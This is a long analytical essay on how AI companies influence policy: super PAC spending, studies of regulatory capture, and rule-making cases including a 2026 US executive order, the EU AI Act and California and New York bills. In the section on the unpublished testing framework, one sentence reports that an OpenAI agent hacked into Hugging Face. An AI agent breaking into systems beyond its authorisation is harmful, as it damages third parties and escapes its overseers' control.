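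A donor may support a candidate who is sure to win in order to gain the goodwill of a future officeholder. Counting how many of the donor's candidates won doesn't measure that goodwill.

Leading the Future's record looked just as good in the summer, when 25 of the 26 candidates it had backed in completed primaries had won, but its results in contested seats in November were much worse. The table covers seven close races described in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua and White, 2026). Some of the money was spent in the primaries, but the last column gives the November results.

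| Race | Network and position | Amount | November result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million, including a linked pro-data-centre committee | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout | $509,000 | Lost |
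| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First, for Scott Singer | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, for Rhett Marques | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts | $263,000 | Won |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races here and spent about 96% of its money in them on candidates who lost. Public First's side won two of four and spent about two-thirds of its money on candidates who lost. Four races each is far too few to say that either network chose better. The results are also harder to interpret because Buckhout and Marques won the primaries in which the networks supported them and lost only later.

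These defeats don't prove that the money was useless, either. Democrats won control of Congress amid anger about data centres, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans. Some of them might have lost by more without the help. To measure the money's effect, a researcher would need similar races that differed only in whether a super PAC spent there, but super PACs don't choose their races at random.

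In South Carolina the money may have hurt Graham's campaign. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and made the donations an issue. Andrews could campaign on the super PACs' spending because they had to disclose it. Rouhandeh describes an advertisement in which another group told voters that data centres were "bankrolling" Graham in return for no regulations.

Voters often can't tell that a campaign has anything to do with AI. Fortune reported that in the Illinois primaries in March 2026, AI and crypto committees ran advertisements that mostly promised to fight President Trump and only occasionally mentioned their industries. A candidate who wins with this help knows who paid for the advertisements but has no mandate from voters on AI policy.

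### Spending as a warning

Super PACs may attack one politician mainly to influence others, White told NPR before the New York primary in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). White said that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the race would send a message to other candidates who were thinking of supporting stricter rules. Bores also warned that the spending would deter other legislators.

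When the threat of election spending works, it leaves almost no record. Suppose a state senator drafts a bill on frontier models, reads that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and quietly drops the bill. The super PAC has killed the bill without spending anything in the senator's district, and the district's filings are as blank as they would be if no AI company had ever heard of the senator. This is why Leading the Future's unspent money matters. In late October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million in cash across its network, according to Sataua. It may have been saving the money for later fights, or it may have concluded that its support was hurting its allies. Sledge's analysis points to the second explanation, since only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by then.

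Election spending can also encourage legislators to back safety bills. Public First's $15 million gave legislators reason to think that someone might pay to defend them if they sponsored a safety bill and came under attack. A legislator weighing the two networks would have to guess which would spend money, and how much. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan reported.

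Altman may be right about elections but wrong about legislation. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, enough for two more attacks on the scale of the one against Bores. Legislators and their staff know whether that money makes them more cautious, but FEC filings don't record it.

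## Interviews, news coverage and public comments

Spending records leave out most dealings between companies and officials. To study these dealings, researchers have interviewed policy experts, coded news articles and analysed the comments that companies send to regulators. Each method detects some kinds of influence much more easily than others.

### What policy experts described

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews about US policy that Kevin Wei and three colleagues held in January and February 2024. They found their experts through lists of people in the field, web searches and their own contacts. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four were based in Europe. The team looked for a range of political views but did not contact anyone who then worked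 for a developer of general-purpose models, so the results describe companies' methods as outsiders saw them.

Wei first asked what regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted. Wei then showed each interviewee a list of channels of influence, which they could add to, and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. A ready-made list helps people remember channels, but it also suggests answers.

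Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. One think-tank executive said that companies in effect set the agenda for regulation when they announce their own safety rules, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. California's legislators later made safety frameworks compulsory. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial, so a company that sets the agenda isn't necessarily doing harm.

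Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, which is direct contact with policymakers through meetings, dinners and hearings. One interviewee reported that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. Another said that US politicians feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would seem rude. Wei and colleagues also cite press reports that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

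Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers whom policymakers consult. An AI ethics researcher recalled being in a small group of critics of corporate influence at FAccT, a leading conference on the social effects of computing. When the group was asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a large share said they had.

Information management, which came up in nine interviews, means withholding facts or releasing them selectively. For example, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Developers still normally released some of this information at the time. A company may have good commercial or security reasons for secrecy, but officials still lack the information.

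Cultural capture through status, meaning deference to people of high standing, came up in seven interviews. The former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful expert information mixed with points that served the company, and a listener without their expertise would struggle to tell the two apart.

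Media capture, meaning influence over journalists or news outlets, also came up in seven interviews. Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host events with outlets such as Politico. A content analysis that AIAL cites found that 67% of the people quoted in the *New York Times*' AI coverage represented technology companies and 6% represented civil society. But both congressional interviewees said news outlets can be very hostile to the technology industry.

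Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They also disagreed about what the public interest required, which anyone alleging capture has to establish. Together they named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal did in more than seven.

The interviewees mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted this was happening. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, agrees that technology firms have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades.

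Some of these answers are now out of date. Only four interviewees called donations and gifts an important channel. One of them cited Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology, and the firm's founders have since become major donors to Leading the Future. The interviewees also said little about enforcement, probably because no government was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose models. The European Union and California now enforce such rules.

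The evidence on preemption has changed even more. Wei and colleagues list preemption by a poor federal law as one way companies could capture the structure of government, but in early 2024 no interviewee thought companies were trying to capture policy through that structure. Leading the Future now openly campaigns for preemption, though preemption by a good federal law would not be capture.

### Counting patterns in the news

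Abeba Birhane of AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and six colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They first drew up a list of 27 patterns in five groups:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations;
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who move to companies they used to oversee;
- market influence, such as using a dominant position to dictate standards;
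- evasion of the law, from ignoring it to retaliating against whistleblowers;
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research, exaggerating what AI can do or playing down its risks.

Two coders read each article separately, marked every pattern they saw and copied out the evidence. They marked exactly the same patterns in only 21 articles, agreed on at least one pattern in another 44, and agreed on none in 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any pattern they couldn't agree on, which left 249 instances. For example, one coder read a partnership between Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of the government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label. Discussions like this catch mistakes, but with so little agreement at the start, another pair of coders might have reached quite a different total.

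Patterns in the knowledge and debate group were the most common, appearing in 55 articles, followed by evasion of the law. Coders found companies disregarding existing laws in 17% of the articles and misinterpreting them in 14%, mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

Calling violations of the law capture stretches the word. A developer that copies books without permission may be breaking the law, but that alone doesn't change what legislators or regulators decide. AIAL's researchers argue that repeated violations cast doubt on enforcement and may become normal. One of Wei's interviewees gave a similar example, saying that Facebook let advertisers target housing advertisements by race for years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening. In that case the law lost much of its force without any lobbying. To show capture, a researcher would still need evidence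 that the company had influenced the enforcers.

The coders also recorded arguments against regulation, which appeared in 49 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race, ranked third, and competitiveness ranked fourth (12). Competitiveness was the most common argument in articles where coders thought a government had adopted the industry's framing.

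AIAL's researchers treat these arguments as attempts to justify capture, but some of the arguments may be correct. A badly written rule can keep a useful product off the market, and two regulators can impose conflicting duties. The coding records that somebody made an argument but does not test whether it was true of the rule in question. An official who repeats the argument may have picked up a slogan or looked at good evidence.

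The choice of articles affected the counts even more than the coding did. The researchers drew 25 articles at random from their existing collection of articles about capture. The other 75 came from a search for news around four events: the UK's AI summit, the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and the later summits in Seoul and Paris. The search returned 24,629 results, of which the researchers kept only articles from Reuters, which an earlier study had rated the most reliable of 11,520 news sites. They then selected titles containing words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" and "rule", removed those that looked irrelevant, and sampled from the remaining 181.

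Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles the researchers collected themselves (40%) but in only 2 of the 75 from Reuters (3%). That is 12% of all 100 articles, but it would have been about 21% if half the articles had come from each source. Neither percentage measures how often companies lobby. Companies lobby every working day, but it becomes news only when somebody exposes it or a large sum is involved, whereas a lawsuit or a fine is news immediately. This probably helps to explain why evasion of the law was so common in the sample.

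Reuters is also unlikely to report ordinary helpful influence, such as an engineer correcting a technical error in a draft bill. So although the coders found signs of capture in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles, this doesn't mean that companies have captured 85% of AI policy, or even that 85% of AI policy news involves capture.

The average number of patterns per article rose from about two around the first three events to about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. Companies may have become more aggressive, or governments more receptive, but Reuters may also have covered the Paris summit differently. AIAL's researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or its effects on regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, a much stronger claim than their counts can support.

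### Comments to federal agencies

When a US agency proposes a rule, or asks for information before drafting one, anyone can submit a written comment. These comments are an obvious place to look for information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material.

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected comments from 40 federal dockets, the public files that agencies keep on each proposal or request. Their regression output lists only 26 dockets. They removed mass-campaign letters and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments, and then used a language model to extract the citations. In a test on comments already labelled by people, the model found 81% to 90% of the marked passages, links and references.

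Tran and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the number of citations varies with the type of commenter when comment length stays the same. Comparing each group's average would mislead, because longer comments cite more and some organisations comment many times. The regression also adjusts for organisations that habitually cite a lot and for dockets that attract more citations. The results are multipliers, with business comments as the baseline. The last column applies each multiplier to four citations, the regression's estimate for a business comment of typical length.

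| Commenter | Citations relative to business | 95% confidence interval | Citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | baseline | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |

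The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance, but all four clearly cited more than businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, while businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Because these associations often represent the same firms, the business figures alone understate how much evidence industry as a whole submits.

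Tran and colleagues found that self-citation was common in every type of organisation. They had expected businesses to cite their own work most, as an earlier study of food companies' comments on public health had found. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. These 38 comprised 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

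The paper's discussion section states that businesses cited their own research most often, but the paper's data contradict this. Universities' own research made up 40% of what they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. However, 64% of the research businesses cited from their own staff had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. Businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters or cite formal literature more often. The few organisations of every kind that keep submitting their own evidence are the group most likely to crowd out other evidence, if any group does.

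This is good evidence against one version of the theory, in which businesses fill their comments with research that nobody else can match. It is weaker evidence against the version in which the volume of comments overwhelms an agency. Businesses filed 709 of the comments, more than any other group, and a regression that compares comments of equal length removes any advantage they gain by writing longer ones. A count of citations also misses technical claims that have no citation. If a developer tells an agency that a proposed test would take six months, and only the developer has the data, the agency depends completely on the developer even though the comment adds nothing to the count.

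The regression also can't show whether regulators were persuaded. Tran and colleagues summarise earlier research on other kinds of federal rules, and some of it found that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final text. But a 2026 analysis of 854 rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. An agency may reject a company's request but cite its comment anyway, mainly to protect itself in court.

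### Who pays for the research

Universities' public comments cite the most research, but companies fund some of it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that thanked a company for funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers, and roughly 40% named no funder.

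Those figures are a lower bound, since researchers may leave a funder out of the acknowledgements. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study that used a broader measure and found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Such ties can include a past job or grant unrelated to the paper, so 59% probably overstates direct influence as much as 9% understates it.

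Industry-funded papers were also more likely to be highly cited: about 12% were, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Companies may be good at picking important work, and their money buys computing power that universities lack. Whatever the reason, a policymaker who looks up the best-known papers on a subject will find more industry-funded ones than their share of the field would suggest.

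Funding can change a field without changing any researcher's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers who already hold convenient views, without interfering in their work. Suppose that 100 researchers are evenly split on whether a product is harmful, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds 25 of those who think it harmless, which lets them publish three papers each. The harmless side now produces 100 papers a year against 50, so two-thirds of new papers favour the company even though all the researchers did honest work.

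Companies can also direct attention to other causes of a problem. Coca-Cola funded research on lack of exercise, a real cause of obesity but not the one that threatened its sales. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same tactic in a Facebook study that blamed political polarisation more on users than on the company's algorithm.

Even the choice of a statistical threshold can matter. One study that Meta ran with outside academics estimated that people who left its platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The result was statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. That correction was good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta used a looser threshold in its own research on the platform's benefits.

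Most of these examples come from social media or older industries. They make it plausible that company money affects which questions AI researchers ask, but they don't measure the effect. Industrial selection can also happen with foundation money. AIAL receives grants from foundations such as Luminate and MacArthur, and a foundation worried about corporate power will naturally support researchers who share its concern.

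### Where the studies conflict

In early 2024, most of Wei's interviewees thought companies had not captured US policy, while in 2026 AIAL's researchers described an emergency. Events in between may explain part of the difference, but different definitions also contribute. Wei and colleagues call something capture only if it makes policy worse for the public, whereas AIAL's coders could mark a pattern even if policy was unaffected, such as when a company complained that a rule was unfair.

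In nine interviews, experts worried that companies control information by withholding it. The comment data don't contradict this, because counting what companies submit can't show what they leave out. Only one interviewee mentioned companies flooding officials with material, which is consistent with the comment study, where Tran and colleagues looked for this tactic and mostly failed to find it.

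Agenda-setting was the most common answer in the interviews, and influence on public debate was the most common category in the news articles. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams drew their lists partly from the same literature on capture, and AIAL's researchers had read Wei's study before they finished theirs. Arguments are also the easiest kind of influence to observe, since companies make them in public and journalists print them.

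None of this work measures how much companies change policy. Experts can be wrong about which tactics succeed, particularly if no one from a company is included to describe the tactics that failed. The interviews and the news study also focus on the AI industry. Ball points out that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies all have reasons to influence an AI regulator, so a policy free of developers' influence might still serve another private interest.

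Businesses may cite less evidence in public comments because they have better access to officials. A firm whose chief executive can phone the head of an agency has less reason to put its best evidence in a comment than a university that can't get a meeting. The European Commission publishes records of its senior officials' meetings, so researchers could test this by checking whether the companies that meet officials most often cite the least evidence in their written submissions.

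## Rules followed from first draft to final text

Researchers can get closer to measuring companies' effect on policy by following a single rule from its first draft to its final text. For each rule, they can ask what officials first proposed, who asked for what, what changed, and what else could explain the change.

Whether a company caused a change it wanted is the hardest question to answer, because officials may have had their own reasons for it, such as a fear of falling behind China. A causal claim is stronger if the company made a specific request before the change, the person who made the change credits the request, and other explanations predict a different change. Refused requests matter too, because a study that records only granted ones will overstate corporate influence.

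Comparing drafts can miss early corporate influence because the first draft outsiders see is rarely the first one officials wrote. Companies may have had their largest effect before anyone leaked or published a draft.

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration, which had until then mostly left AI developers alone, began planning how to examine such models before release. The early options included a formal government review, and White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs.

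The review had become voluntary by the time a full draft leaked in May. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the text. A developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered.

Three people told Politico that industry officials wanted the 90 days cut to 14, and one person said the officials had also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, but Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called President Trump to object (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive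 order*). The Standard reported that Musk denied killing the order.

A call from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently stepped down as the president's AI adviser, seems to have been decisive. Sacks told Trump that reviews would slow American companies in the race with China and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony, and signed a revised order on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the final text, which anyone can compare with the earlier version.

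| Provision | Reported request | Leaked draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest review period | 14 days (industry officials) | 90 days | 30 days |
| Taking part | Voluntary (Sacks) | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Clause against compulsory licensing | Include it (Sacks) | Included | Included, in the same words |
| Who decides which models count | Intelligence agencies (industry officials) | NSA director | NSA director |
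| Commerce Department's part | Keep its lead on testing (the department) | Officials consult the head of its standards institute | Officials consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of the institute |

Apart from small changes of wording, the final text differs from the leaked draft only in the review period and the mention of the Commerce Secretary. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the 30-day review period and the voluntary framework, and with pushing for the clause against licensing. But the leaked draft already contained the clause and made the framework voluntary, so the call on 21 May can't have produced either, though Sacks may have won both in earlier discussions.

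The shorter review period is good evidence of industry influence. Before the change, industry officials asked for the period to be cut by 76 days, and the signed order cut it by 60. Two officials told WIRED (*This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*) that the administration had changed little else of substance. Other people familiar with the process said Trump approved the order because he felt industry would accept 30 days.

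The other explanations fit less well. Several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony at short notice, which might explain a delay but not a shorter review. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said Trump "just hates regulation". That explains his dropping the order better than his signing it twelve days later with the same structure. People in the technology industry had also asked why the Treasury should have a leading role in fixing software flaws. If that objection had stopped the order, the Treasury's role should have shrunk, but it stayed the same. The Next Web (2026) describes a struggle for control among the Commerce Department, national security officials and pro-industry aides, which could explain the mention of the Commerce Secretary.

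Here, too, industry did more than stop a rule. According to WIRED, executives at several of the largest AI firms told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then revived the order. Bessent also wanted to start talks with China about a similar system, but the administration had to settle its own policy first.

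Whether the shorter 30-day period counts as capture depends on how much time the testers need. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the benefits of the 90-day draft outweighed its drawbacks, but they took seriously the objections that participating developers would release their models later than others and that the government might lack the staff for long reviews. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified and the government had used its full time, its testers would have been reviewing about six models at once under the 90-day limit and about two under the 30-day limit. A shorter review might therefore be more thorough if staff are scarce, or useless if the dangerous abilities take two months to find.

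The verdict also depends on the starting point. President Biden's order had required developers of powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office (PPC Land, 2026). The June 2026 order is a large retreat compared with Biden's, but a small step towards oversight compared with the rules in force on 1 June 2026.

The companies also did not control what the administration did next. Two weeks after the signing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". By the end of June, some in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

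### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary system with AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it wouldn't disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the administration was also dealing with "many more" companies than those three.

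Even the invited companies hadn't seen the final details when they arrived for a meeting on 4 August, Semafor reported, and officials didn't let them copy or photograph the document there. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published the document.

Outsiders know of the framework's contents through people at or near the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, and doesn't clearly define which abilities bring a model under review. One source paraphrased the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". A month later, after an OpenAI agent had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework has no process for telling the public about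 incidents that advanced models cause before their release.

None of this shows what the three developers changed. To find out, a researcher would need the July draft, the companies' edits and the final text, all of which are secret. The developers may have asked officials to leave out public incident reporting, or the draft may never have included it. The exemption for open models would be an odd request from companies that mainly sell closed ones, because it spares their competitors a review that they face themselves. Early government access could give the three developers an advantage, and Nolan (2026) reported that smaller developers have complained about being left out.

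The government has a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a published list of dangerous abilities and test methods could help attackers. But the order classified only the benchmarking of models' hacking abilities, and the framework is unclassified. So this case shows that three companies had privileged access to the drafting of rules for their own products, but it can't show whether they used that access well or badly.

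### The EU AI Act

European legislators publish their positions at several stages, which leaves a much better record. The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use and had no specific provisions for general-purpose models. EU governments and members of the European Parliament then discussed treating such models as high-risk, which would have imposed heavy duties on developers regardless of how customers used the models.

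In a paper that it sent to EU officials in September 2022, and that TIME published the following June, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model wasn't high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The version that Parliament adopted in June 2023 gave "foundation models" a separate and shorter list of duties. OpenAI had got what it asked for, but the evidence doesn't show that its lobbying caused the change. Other large technology companies had made similar arguments, and a category based on a product's intended use is hard to apply to a model with no particular use. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also persuaded many legislators that these models needed some rules, which pushed the text toward more regulation.

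In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Two promising young developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. Mistral had help from Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The governments also wanted European competitors to American firms for economic and strategic reasons, so they might have taken the same position without any lobbying.

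Those who wanted voluntary rules for general-purpose AI models mostly lost. The deal that negotiators reached on the EU AI Act in December 2023 kept binding duties for all such models, with lighter ones for open models, and added stricter duties for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Mistral, which had wanted a voluntary system, avoided the strictest duties at first because its models were well below that threshold.

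Companies tried again in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August.

Four months after the letter, however, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the main deadline by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028. The companies had asked for a 24-month delay on everything, but the amendment did not delay the rules for general-purpose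 models.

The Commission had a practical reason to delay the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but the European standards bodies were far behind schedule in writing them. Many governments had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the Commission had wanted to please the signatories, it would probably have eased both sets of rules somewhat. The letter may still have made the delay longer or easier to propose, and by then the Commission was anxious about Europe's competitiveness in general. But the Omnibus is weak evidence that AI developers can rewrite European law, and the developers of frontier models gained least from it.

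### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The Attorney General could have sued a developer over unsafe practices before anyone was harmed, and a new state division would have overseen the field.

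In July Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. Among other changes, it asked them to drop the new division and limit lawsuits to cases where a catastrophe had occurred. In August Wiener dropped the division and largely barred the state from suing before any harm occurred, except over imminent threats. He said publicly that the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry, though they didn't include everything Anthropic had requested.

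This case has the clearest evidence here that a company's requests caused changes to a bill. Anthropic made specific requests in writing, the changes followed within weeks, and the bill's sponsor explained why he had made them. It is debatable whether the changes harmed the public. Anthropic again argued that it was too early for prescriptive rules and that developers would take care if they were liable for the results. The obvious objection is that a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims.

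After the amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and didn't consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. Taken at face value, this is an argument for a broader law, which the companies opposing the bill didn't want. It also can't fully explain his veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which again covers only models trained with enormous computing power. The companies' opposition may have decided the matter, but so may opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress, or from prominent academics such as Fei-Fei Li, who feared damage to open research. Nobody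 has shown that the companies caused the veto.

SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did. It doesn't ban the release of unreasonably risky models, require developers to be able to shut a model down, or create special liability for catastrophes. Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are in SB 53. Wiener also had reason to write a bill that the same governor would sign. If industry pressure produced the veto, it also shaped SB 53, even where no company asked for a particular clause.

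Companies' requests had mixed results. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Technology companies had fought such requirements elsewhere, and Wiener removed this one in September, a few days before Anthropic endorsed the bill. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes only a narrow version of this idea, which lets the state accept certain federal incident reports in place of its own.

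### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology investors and trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. Hochul negotiated a rewrite, based largely on California's law, that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

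The industry gained most of what a realistic lobbyist could have hoped for, but Hochul also wanted to match California's law, which would produce almost the same text. She presented the New York law as a benchmark shared with California. Developers can comply with one set of rules more easily than with two, and Congress would find it harder to dismiss a common standard in two large states as a patchwork. The need to match California explains the missing ban and the smaller fines, but not the stricter parts that survived, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, bargained to keep some of these.

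President Trump added to the pressure on 11 December 2025, about a week before Hochul agreed to sign, by ordering federal officials to act against state AI laws. Because all three pressures pushed in the same direction, nobody can tell from the change in the text how much the companies contributed to it.

### The fight over preemption

Companies that dislike these state laws would rather have Congress override them. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state AI bills and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed this provision as too blunt. Many state attorneys general and a group of Republican governors also opposed it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to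 remove it.

Supporters tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In his December order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money, but a president can't repeal a state law.

In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI and from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their laws protecting children, and control over their own use of AI. The administration argued that AI development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy, and that fifty different sets of rules would weaken the country's position against its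 rivals. The plan would save developers money, but the argument about borders doesn't depend on that, since a model trained in one state is on sale in the others within minutes.

The next proposal was a draft bill of June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which included a three-year freeze on state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It offered more in return, requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In about a year, the proposed freeze had shrunk from ten years to three, and from most AI rules to those on development.

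The most likely reason for these concessions is the earlier bill's defeat. After a vote of 99 to 1, the sponsors of any new bill needed to win over people who had opposed the old one. The concessions weren't enough. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Trahan later co-sponsored another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of oversight.

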